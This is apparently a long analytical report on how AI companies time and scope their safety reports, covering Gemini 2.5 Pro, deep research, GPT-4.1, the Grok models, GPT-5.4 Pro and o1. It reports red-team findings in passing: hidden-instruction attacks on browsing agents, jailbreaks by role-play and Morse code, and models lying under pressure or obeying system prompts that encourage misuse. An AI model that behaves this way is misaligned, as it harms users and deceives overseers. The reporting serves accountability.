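
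The same sentence would probably pass if the experts had spent a month with the final version and found nothing serious, even though it gives no dates, names or scores. The audience also matters, because the FTC judges a claim aimed at a specialist group by how that group would understand it. A summary that misleads the public in a launch post might not mislead researchers who read the tables beneath it.

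### When the companies' defences hold

A launch post has to be short, and few customers want a list of checkpoints, so a company can fairly leave out details that would not change what customers conclude. Brevity does not justify leaving out that the experts failed to reach a conclusion about Larch 2, which would have taken one more clause to mention. It is also a weak excuse for Google's Gemini 2.0 post, which included a web-browsing prototype's 83.5% score on a capability benchmark but no safety scores.

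Companies also point out that the details are in the system card. This works if the public can read the card at launch, the post links to it, and it contains the details. Google released the experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash before publishing the model's card. Even when a card exists, the evidence may be in another document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, for example, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the evaluation approach and safety policies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives no credit for information outside the report, so that important facts do not get lost between documents. The companies' own indexes don't always show what was available on launch day either. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has one column for the date each card was "published or updated", so a later update can replace the original date.

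Some findings would help attackers, so a company should not publish a jailbreak that still works or the steps its model gave for growing a pathogen. In their comparison, Reed and colleagues counted a detail as reported if the company said it was withholding it because it was sensitive and a third party had vouched for it. They note that a company can usually publish an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which version the testers had, how long they had it or whether they reached a conclusion. A company that cites security for leaving those out should give the public a specific reason.

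The last defence, that reassurance is proper when the measured risk is low, holds provided the tests could have detected a high risk. GPT-4.5's low hacking scores are somewhat reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out its best performance. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes cyber tests on which a Meta model had scored poorly. When other researchers repeated them with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still had no dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta had reached the right conclusion from evidence that could not support it. Under the FTC's substantiation rule, a company that advertises a conclusion without adequate evidence breaks the law even if the conclusion is true, although the agency may then decide not to pursue the claim.

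## Safety reports published after the launch

OpenAI and Google have both launched important models weeks or months before publishing a safety report. Until the report came out, the public had little evidence of the testing beyond the company's own statements. Even afterwards, it was hard to tell which tests had been run before the launch.

### How to measure a reporting delay

The delay is the number of days from the first day members of the public could use the model to the day the company published the first version of its safety report, with launch day as day zero. The launch post usually gives the launch date. If the company let in different groups on different days, it helps to record each date, because the company may argue that only the last one counts.

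Companies often replace a safety report without changing its web address, which can make the first version hard to find. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025 and expanded it on 28 April, but the cover of a later copy gives only the date of the latest update, 9 May. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, links to copies that the Internet Archive saved before and after the expansion, on 17 April and 2 May.

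A report's text may have changed since the date it carries. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February 2025 on the company's website. Its text describes four categories of dangerous capability, but its table lists only three, omitting persuasion. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework that April, so it probably changed the table after publication.

| Model | First public access | First safety report | Reporting delay |
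|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |

The launch dates come from the companies' own posts: OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) and *Introducing deep research* (2025), and Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The report dates come from the reports themselves. TIME gave a delay of 22 days for deep research, one day fewer than the gap between OpenAI's dates.

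OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out 87 days after the model's launch, but it is mainly about speech, which the company was still offering only in a limited trial. For text and images, OpenAI wrote that it had found no risks beyond those in its earlier cards for GPT-4. The delay was therefore less serious than it looks, although the model had been in ChatGPT since May.

OpenAI released deep research first to Pro subscribers. Plus subscribers got it on 25 February, the day OpenAI published the system card, so for them there was no delay. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, measuring the delay only up to the first card makes Google look better, because that card contained no results from tests for dangerous capabilities. Google added those on 28 April, 34 days after the launch.

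### What the launch posts contained

A late report matters less if the launch post already gives the main findings. In its post on GPT-4o, OpenAI described a staged release in which safety evaluations of the full audio and vision abilities would continue before more people received them.

In its post on deep research, OpenAI warned that the tool could invent facts, mistake rumours for authoritative information and sound more certain than it should. The company promised "even more rigorous testing" in the weeks ahead, but the post as first published did not describe any completed safety tests. The next day, OpenAI added a paragraph saying that it had conducted "rigorous safety testing" on the early version of its o3 model that powers the tool, had rated that model a medium risk, and had run extra tests on the dangers of browsing the web. It said it would publish a system card when it gave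 Plus users access.

A copy of the page saved on 21 February, before the card existed, already contains this paragraph. OpenAI had therefore announced its timetable publicly, and kept to it.

Pro users still lacked some useful information for 23 days. Because deep research reads web pages on the user's behalf, hidden instructions in a page could make it give a false answer or leak private data. According to the card, after extra training such attacks succeeded in at most 0.5% of OpenAI's text-only tests and 2.6% of those involving images. The company expected some real attacks to be more advanced. Outside testers had also got round some of the model's refusals with role-play, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. Someone deciding in early February whether to give the tool confidential files would especially have wanted to know about the risk from hidden instructions.

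Google's post on Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least informative, with no mention of safety testing. In it, Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, called the model the company's most intelligent and gave its scores in reasoning, mathematics, science and coding.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to June 2025

On launch day, Google offered the "experimental" model to developers through its AI Studio website and to paying subscribers in the Gemini app. Within days it extended access to all users of the free app, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Google said on X that it wanted to give more people access to the model as soon as possible.

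On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*) that the company had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before releasing the model, and that more safety information was forthcoming. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

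The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental, according to TIME. Doshi said Google releases such versions in a limited way, collects feedback and improves the model, then publishes a card at the production launch covering safety tests it has already done. But by the time Doshi spoke, the release was no longer limited in any ordinary sense.

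Google published the card on 16 April, earlier than it had to under Doshi's explanation, when it was calling the model a "preview". Google Cloud's product page *Gemini 2.5 Pro* dates the finished version to 17 June.

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is eight pages long, including the cover, and about two of those pages are on safety. Google reported that the model broke Google's content rules less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro on automated tests, by 3.6 percentage points for text and 4.2 points for questions about images. As with Gemini 2.0 Flash, it did not publish the underlying rates. The card lists tests for dangerous capabilities but gives no results, and it does not mention outside testers.

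Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". He gave two possible explanations for the missing results, reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google might have launched the model before finishing its safety tests, and might still not have finished them. Or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the model was available to all users. Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and said it would publish a fuller report once for each model family.

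Twelve days later, Google expanded the card to 17 pages and added results on dangerous capabilities. The model was still a preview, which counts against Bankston's second explanation.

In the version of the model card dated 9 May, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the "critical capability levels" in its safety framework, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. But the model had crossed an alert threshold, or early warning, for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. On a new set of hacking challenges, the March version of the model solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 of medium difficulty and 4 of 12 hard ones, which were set at the level of an experienced professional. Google thought a model might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, and it was speeding up its work on safeguards.

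Google's documents don't make clear whether it knew this when it launched the model. In the first card, Google wrote that evaluations had taken place "prior to release" and included dangerous-capability tests in the list that followed. It did not specify whether it meant the experimental release in March or the preview in April. The 9 May version leaves out "prior to release" and adds that evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given Google confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

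That sentence reflects how Google's framework works. The company sets each alert threshold well below the critical level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. It can then release a new model based on tests of an old one. This method saves work, and in this case the assumption was right. But the method depends on fairly smooth progress, so Google also runs tests when a model's capabilities jump exceptionally. If the company ran the hacking tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro only after 25 March, people were using the model before Google knew that it had crossed the alert threshold.

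The updated card also gave different results for the same March model, which is a reason to keep the original. The improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions about images shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8. The improvement in following instructions safely fell from 12.6 points to 4.3, while the improvement on text rose from 3.6 to 7.0. Google said that it had improved its tests and that the new figures were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. This explanation is reasonable, but anyone who had relied on the April figures would have had too favorable a view of how the model handled images.

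The last report in the series was Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a long technical report on the whole model family. Nolan (2025) wrote in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that a longer report came out in late June, months after the full release. The gap was about two weeks at most according to Google Cloud's date for the finished version, though by then the public had been using earlier versions for three months.

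### The parliamentarians' letter and Google's reply

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for digital rights. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the company's chief executive, now has 63 signatories.

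The signatories complained that no safety report had accompanied the launch, that the card lacked substance on external evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies took part. They rejected the "experimental" label as an excuse, on the grounds that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They wanted Google to:

- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model;
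- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- name the government agencies and independent testers for each release, and give the dates of their testing.

The letter slightly overstates the delay, saying the card appeared after a month when it took 22 days. It also omits the dangerous-capability results that Google added on 28 April. Its complaint about external evaluations still applied to the expanded card. Google wrote that "third party external testers" had examined the model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it did not name them and reported only its own findings. This left a gap in the evidence on chemical weapons, because Google's staff did not ask the model open-ended questions about them and left chemistry to the external testers, whose results Google never published.

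Google told Nolan that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. Its spokesperson said that Google's models "undergo rigorous safety checks" as part of their development, including checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

When TIME asked for details, the company confirmed that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. It also named three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME did not report when those three had access, so any of them may have tested the model before the launch.

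In its reply, Google answered one of the complaints by confirming, almost five months after Nolan and Kahn first asked, that a government body had tested the model. It did not explain why the report was late or respond to the request for a timetable.

It also gives a false impression of the order of events. Most people would assume that checks in a "development process" happen before the public gets the product. Google could argue that it was still developing Gemini 2.5 Pro until June and that the institute did its work in that period. That would make the statement true, but the lawmakers were complaining about what happened in March, and the institute's tests could not have affected the decision to release the model then. Google could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding the words "after its public release".

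It is less clear whether Google broke its promises. The White House and Seoul commitments set no deadline for reports, and neither does the passage that Nolan and Kahn quote from the G7 code of conduct of October 2023. Even PauseAI claims only that the late report violated the "spirit" of the Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment. A promise to report means little if the company can choose any date, but the wording of the commitments is as much to blame for that as Google is.

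PauseAI's other charge is better founded. Google promised in Seoul to explain what part outsiders played in testing. It could have done so for Gemini 2.5 Pro in one sentence, but from April to August it didn't.

### How much a late report matters

Critics say that a late safety report reaches people after they have been exposed to the risks. They are right about deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the findings on hidden instructions and hacking.

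A safety report published on launch day is valuable because it proves that the results in it existed by then. A report published three weeks later might come from a company that tested on time and wrote slowly, or from one that launched first and tested afterwards. Critics object that a late report cannot inform the decision to release, but neither can a launch-day report. By then the company, which has its own results, has already decided, and outsiders have no say in it.

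Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into safety later. Her comparison fits only if the testing itself was late. Google denied that it was, but when a report comes out late, the public cannot tell when the testing was done.

The GPT-4o system card combines testing from before and after the model's launch on 13 May 2024. It reports that more than 100 external red teamers worked on the model from early March until late June, more than six weeks after the launch. In the last of four phases, 65 of them tested the voice feature in the iPhone app, before OpenAI released it widely. But the card does not date the phases, so the total of 100 is not evidence of how much testing took place before the launch.

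Defenders say that the companies tested on time and only published the results late. OpenAI's claim about deep research is quite specific. In the card, OpenAI separates the tests it ran before the Pro launch on 2 February from the further "human probing and automated testing" it did before admitting more users, but readers cannot assume that every score predates the launch. Google's claim covers its internal evaluations and may well be true of them. Whether the dangerous-capability tests were also done before launch is unproven, and the UK institute's tests were not.

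One argument for giving companies some time after a launch is that a strict deadline can push safety staff to rush their tests, or to spend the last days before the launch editing a document instead of looking for problems. But the company chooses the launch date. It can also publish the main results, the version tested and the names of the testers at launch, and publish the long report later. OpenAI's added paragraph on deep research was a limited version of this.

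The argument that previews carry less risk depends on how many people can use them and for what. OpenAI at first limited deep research to 100 queries a month for each Pro user, and kept it out of the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area until 5 February. These limits reduced the number of people exposed, but not necessarily the harm that any one of them could do. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro had hundreds of millions of potential users by early April. Google had also released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash months before publishing its model card, so by 2025 releasing models before their cards was becoming a habit.

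Some of Google's rivals did worse. When the lawmakers wrote their letter, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had launched in July. Nolan judged Meta's card for Llama 4 to be about as brief as Google's first one, and OpenAI had declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1. By the time of the letter, Google's expanded card gave more detail on dangerous capabilities than any of these companies had given for those models. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the campaign had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London. These are good reasons not to treat Google as the worst offender, but they don't affect whether Google kept its own promises.

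### Google's launches from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google did better with its next flagship, Gemini 3, which it released on 18 November 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* that the model card for the Pro version had leaked early that morning. The card was therefore ready by launch day, but the leak does not show when Google published it, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives only "November, 2025" as its date.

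Google also published its dangerous-capability results separately this time, in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). That document too is dated only by month. If the month is right, it came out between zero and 12 days after the launch, compared with 34 days for the same kind of results on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google apparently did not give the lawmakers the names they requested, since the Substack thezvi criticised it for still not identifying its outside testers.

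The record is less clear for later models. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is dated only "February 2026", so the date doesn't show whether Google published it on launch day. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes a much faster pace of releases by September. It is unclear whether each of those models, and Gemini 4 after them, came with a report on launch day. Archived copies of Google's model-card page from each launch date would show whether they did.

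Gemini 3 came out six weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, so a short delay in publishing its safety report would not have broken state law. For any later model that the law covers, even a one-day delay would break it. The law requires most of what the parliamentarians asked for on deployment and timing, but it does not require companies to name the testers or say when they did their work.

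## Launches with no safety report

Companies launch some models without a safety report. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, and xAI did the same with Grok 4 that July. In March 2026 OpenAI launched two versions of GPT-5.4, and its report covered only the weaker one. People who find no report for a model need to know whether one exists under another name and, if not, whether the company has a good reason for not publishing one.

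### How to tell whether a report is missing

Companies often put evidence about one model in a report on another. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, notes that Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on Gemini 3 Pro for details of its dangerous-capability tests. Names can also vary within a document. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) from xAI calls the model "Grok 4.2" in its tables. The company now also trades as SpaceXAI.

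Before concluding that a report is missing, it is worth taking these steps:

1. Search the company's list of reports for the model's exact name, its family and its predecessor.
2. Open any likely report and look for results from the model itself, since a mention in the introduction is not enough.
3. Check the launch post and the pages of other companies that sell the model, which may link to a report.
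4. Look at archived copies from launch day, because a report that is online now may have appeared later.
5. Ask the company, and note whether it answers.

If the search finds only a report on an older or weaker model, the company is relying on an argument that those tests are enough for the new model. That argument may be reasonable for a small update, but it is less convincing if the company advertises the new model as a big improvement.

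A company's reason for not publishing a safety report is more convincing if it follows a rule that the company announced before the launch and has applied to other models. Outsiders should also be able to check whether the model fits the rule. Even a good reason covers only some risks. A model that is too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon may still give dangerous advice to a suicidal teenager.

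### GPT-4.1 and the "not a frontier model" defence

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, while promoting it as better than GPT-4o at writing software and following instructions. When TechCrunch asked about the missing report, a spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and there would be no separate system card.

CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* describes a test of GPT-4.1 by SplxAI, a firm that sells red teaming. SplxAI set up a financial advice chatbot and wrote 11 security rules for it, on matters such as leaking data and producing harmful content. In more than 1,000 simulated conversations, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

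SplxAI had written the chatbot's instructions for GPT-4o, which gave the older model an advantage. OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit instructions. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not solve the problem, and in some cases made it worse, but SplxAI got better results when it spent four to five hours writing a new set from scratch. The test therefore shows that a business could make its chatbot less secure by switching models and keeping its old instructions, as Dominik Jurinčić of SplxAI expected many to do. It does not show that GPT-4.1 was less safe when set up well. CyberScoop gives no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how often either model failed. SplxAI also has a commercial interest in finding problems.

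OpenAI responded by pointing CyberScoop to two of its own documents. The first, its Preparedness Framework, focuses on severe harms and on models that might plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The second, a 2023 post, limited OpenAI's testing promise to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", using the same words as the White House commitments.

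GPT-4.1 was in scope when compared with the models of 2023, because OpenAI was selling it as an improvement on GPT-4o, itself a successor to GPT-4. But OpenAI had a good case that it was out of scope when compared with the models available at its launch, since the company released o3, a stronger reasoning model, in the same month.

On either reading, the defence is mainly about catastrophic risk. A model that trails the best ones is unlikely to give criminals a dangerous new ability, so OpenAI could reasonably spend less time testing GPT-4.1 for that. But being behind the frontier does not make a model better at keeping customers' data private. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had published safety reports for earlier fine-tuned models, so its practice had changed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote that it was better to drop a commitment than to leave it in place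 and not follow it, but that OpenAI should be clearer that it had backed off.

In May 2025, about a month after the launch, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub, which included the model's scores for refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks and avoiding false statements. The page gave much less information than a system card, but it covered the kind of everyday failure that the "not a frontier model" defence doesn't address. OpenAI could have published the same scores at launch without writing a full report.

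### Grok 4 and its critics

xAI could not have used OpenAI's defence for Grok 4. At the launch event on 9 July 2025, Elon Musk called the model smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The developer Willison (2025) noted soon afterwards that it had no model card.

More than a week after launching Grok 4, xAI had not answered questions about whether a card existed, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). The claim that xAI had tested the model came from Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. He wrote on X that it was false to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

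Much of the criticism came from researchers at rival companies. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, Al-Sibai quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI calling xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Barak said that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to launch without documentation.

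Barak and Marks both worked for companies that compete with xAI. Barak acknowledged this and said the criticism was "not about competition". Marks conceded that OpenAI and Google had problems with their own safety reporting. Their jobs are a reason to be cautious about words like "reckless", but anyone could check whether a card existed. Marks went too far in saying that xAI did nothing to assess safety before launch and document it, because xAI could have assessed safety without documenting it. Hendrycks was not a neutral witness either, since he was an adviser to xAI.

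Microsoft offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, so it had less reason to criticise the model. But it states on its product page for *Grok 4* that its own tests found the model less aligned than other models it offers directly, with a higher risk of harmful output and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

### The card that xAI published in August 2025

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the words "last updated" and the date 20 August 2025. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, calls it the company's first model card. If it came out on that date, the reporting delay was 42 days. It also means that xAI did have a report on Grok 4 by 29 August, when the British parliamentarians wrote to Google.

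The card has only seven pages of text before the references, but it contains real results. xAI sent the model thousands of harmful requests in six languages, and the model answered at most 1% of them, even with a jailbreak. It carried out 14% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a test of models that can use tools. On MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, it lied 43% of the time.

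The most serious findings were in biology. The version on xAI's website scored 71% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and the version for developers scored 60%, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI responded by adding filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons. The card also cites unnamed third-party testing that found the model less capable at hacking than a human professional.

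These results support Hendrycks's statement that xAI tested for dangerous capabilities, but the card gives no dates for the tests. It covers the versions "now available to our customers", meaning those of August. Much of the good behaviour also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything. xAI changed its prompts after the launch, and the card does not show when the company added the filters. So Barak could have been right about Grok 4 in July even if xAI's low figures were accurate in August.

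xAI had also just published a safety framework, which allowed it to deploy a model only if the model lied on less than half of the MASK questions. AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A week later xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose own card gave a rate of 71.9%. The LessWrong version of the post points out that xAI did not directly acknowledge exceeding its limit. In the card, xAI argued that people would use the model mainly for programming, so the result was not a serious concern. The public knew about the breach only because xAI had published the card.

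### What xAI has done for later Grok models

xAI has published cards much more regularly since then. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) came out in September and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November, and in both xAI states that it tested the model before release. Grok 4 Fast was a cheaper model with abilities close to Grok 4's. A company can evidently write a short report on a model that does not advance the frontier, which weakens OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1.

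At the end of December, just before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a new framework and said that it complied with the law.

The Grok 4.20 card of April 2026 adds an automated audit in which another AI system pressures the model in realistic scenarios. xAI disclosed that Grok 4.20 obeyed system prompts that encouraged misuse in 32% of cases, up from 16% for Grok 4. It also disclosed that outside testers had received an early version of the model.

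Readers can find other changes only by checking the old card too. Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, up from 14% for Grok 4. Attacks using hidden instructions succeeded 33% of the time on the AgentDojo test, up from 2%. xAI compares the two models on most of the card's other tests but leaves Grok 4 out of the table with these results. Different test set-ups may account for some of the rise, but xAI should have given the earlier figures and explained the difference. In the text, xAI also says that Grok 4.20 did worse than people at planning genetic cloning, but the table shows the model scoring 67% and people 60%.

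Late safety reports are still a problem. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, but xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. That six-day delay is far shorter than the one for Grok 4, but SB 53 allows no delay. If SB 53 covers Grok 4.5 and xAI had not already published the required information elsewhere, xAI broke the law.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the date 12 August, the same day that *Grok 4.6*, a third-party reference page, gives for the release. Five days later xAI corrected the results of four tests, including those on hacking, self-harm and honesty, and listed the corrections at the front of the card.

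xAI has also begun to cite outside work. In *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), it publicised an analysis by the biology software company LatchBio, which found that Grok 4.6 was the only model it tested to score above 50% both at refusing disguised dangerous requests and at answering routine ones. The analysis came out on 1 September, almost three weeks after the launch, so it is useful evidence about the model but not about pre-deployment testing.

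### GPT-5.4 Pro and the case for testing the strongest version

OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together on 5 March 2026. Pro costs much more, takes longer and is meant for the hardest tasks. The system card covers only Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art; Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) reports finding no public safety tests of Pro.

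They had noticed the problem by accident. While working on another evaluation, they spent $6,000 running biology tasks on an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, when they had meant to use GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did much better than they expected, and when they tried to check its scores against OpenAI's, they found that it had no system card either.

Their main argument is that safety tests should cover the strongest system people can use. With tools, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, ahead of 53.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A system that leads on difficult academic questions may also lead on dangerous questions about viruses. If so, a report on Thinking alone would understate what the public could now do. OpenAI also markets Pro as a separate, better product.

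A commenter on the post defended OpenAI, arguing that Pro is probably the same model as Thinking rather than a separately trained one, with extra software that has it attempt a question several times and selects the best answer. Customers can do something similar by putting a question to Thinking many times and asking a model to choose. The commenter argued that if OpenAI's tests show Thinking is safe when used that way, Pro needs no separate report. Mahajan and the co-author accepted that Pro probably worked this way and added a correction to the top of their post. They also acknowledged that others had raised the issue before, about o3-pro and GPT-5.

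The defence is sound only if OpenAI tested Thinking with about as many attempts as Pro has, and with as good a way of choosing between them. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that it had also run its biological tests on the Pro version, because repeated attempts can raise scores and the standard model was already close to the "High" threshold. That is a sensible rule, and it suggests that OpenAI should have published either results for GPT-5.4 Pro or a sentence explaining why Thinking's results left enough margin. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI tested Pro privately, though Mahajan and the co-author said they would bet significant money that it had not tested Pro as thoroughly as Thinking.

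They also conceded that GPT-5.4 Pro was "highly unlikely" to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI controls access to the model and runs filters that detect requests about weapons. They were concerned about the precedent and about researchers losing track of how fast dangerous abilities were growing. SB 53 may not help, since it requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and OpenAI could argue that running the same model several times does not modify it.

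Mahajan and a co-author proposed that a team of one to three people run a standard set of existing safety tests on every major model that launches without a proper report. These tests could not replace testing before launch, but they could fill some of the gap within days. They thought the main obstacle was the cost of computing.

### How the companies compared in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index compares nine companies, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and grades from a panel of seven experts. The table shows the grades for risk assessment and what the institute found in the reports of five American companies.

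| Company and model | Grade | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour tested | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Needs strong safeguards against misuse for known weapons |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | The same, except manipulation | "High" capability in biology, chemistry and hacking |
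| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | All five | Below every critical level, but past the alert threshold for hacking |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | All except manipulation | "High" weapons risk without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D- | Weapons, hacking, dishonesty and sycophancy, but not AI research | No risk level given |

The best grade is only a C+, partly because none of the companies had run an experiment comparing how well people can do something dangerous with and without its current flagship model. The institute also had to assume that the companies' reports were truthful.

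xAI's low grade is partly due to timing. The institute assessed Grok 4.1, although xAI had published the Grok 4.20 card, with its new alignment audit, eight weeks before the evidence deadline. A reviewer complained of "gaping holes", including the lack of data on AI research. The Grok 4.5 card, published after the deadline, has such data, including a test of fixing the systems used to train AI. But xAI presents a high score on that test as a selling point and does not discuss whether it increases the risk.

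The least informative documents came from companies other than these five. The institute found no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3.

Meta has improved considerably since Llama 4, which had only a brief model card. For Muse Spark, it published a Safety and Preparedness Report of at least 70 pages, and the institute found that the final round of tests used the version Meta released. Meta also tested a version without refusals, which makes it less likely that refusals hid the model's capabilities. Meta launched an update, Muse Spark 1.3, in early September 2026. The original report should not count as evidence about the update unless Meta has shown that the earlier results still apply.

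Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash has a model card, so it does not belong among the models with no report. It is unclear whether the card was online on launch day.

### Why page counts are a poor measure

Report length is a poor basis for ranking companies because the reports differ widely in content. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered about 476,000 words from 22 cards and found that some consisted mostly of capability scores, while others gave much more space to safety.

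Grok 4.6 has been described as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. Its card is 40 pages long, compared with eight for Grok 4.20, but xAI states that the card's primary purpose is to detail what the model can do. The first safety test is on page 28, after long sections on programming, office work and engineering. The safety material is only about twice as long as in the Grok 4.20 card, and the table of contents no longer lists an alignment audit. The Grok 4.20 card is also more informative about sabotage.

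Counting topics is better than counting pages, but neither measures how good the tests were. *AI Transparency Atlas* used three language models to judge whether companies' documents covered each topic on a list in detail, briefly or not at all. xAI scored about 80%, among the best results, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company a D- for risk assessment. Both results can be right, because a company can describe a weak test in detail.

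A more useful approach is to pick one serious risk and check whether a reader can judge it from the report. On the virology test, xAI reported a score of 65.5% for Grok 4.5 and called the model's knowledge of dangerous biology "solid but sub-threshold". The biology section omits both the threshold and the human experts' score. The much shorter Grok 4 card gave the experts' score, 22%, and stated that the model had beaten them.

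## Whether the tested model was the one released

A safety report published on launch day can contain honest results and still describe an earlier checkpoint that the public never received. OpenAI's report on o1, a reasoning model it launched on 5 December 2024, is useful for learning to spot this because the company later disclosed which tests it had run on which version.

### How to match each result to a version

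The first step is to note the released model's name and date, then search the safety report for words such as "checkpoint", "snapshot", "near-final", "earlier", "launch candidate" and "may vary". Companies often scatter this information through the report. In the launch-day copy of the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), the relevant sentences are on pages 2, 10, 13 and 15.

It helps to list each important result alongside the model version the company says it tested. If the company doesn't name a version, the entry should be "not stated", because assuming it tested the final one would be a guess. For any result from an older version, readers also need to know what the company changed afterwards and whether it repeated the test.

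For o1, the list looks like this. It combines the launch-day card with a correction that OpenAI published two weeks later.

| Part of the o1 card | Version tested | Did the launch-day card give it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, false statements, bias | Release version | No |
| Deception in the model's written reasoning | Release version according to the correction, o1-preview according to the section itself | Yes, as o1-preview |
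| Developers' custom instructions | Not stated | No |
| Dangerous capabilities | Near-final checkpoint | Yes, in one sentence |
| External red teaming | Near-final checkpoint according to the correction, "various snapshots" according to the section itself | Partly |
| METR's tests of autonomy | "An earlier checkpoint" | Yes |
| Tests by the US and UK government institutes | "A version of the o1 model", with no results | No |

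### What OpenAI disclosed about o1, and when

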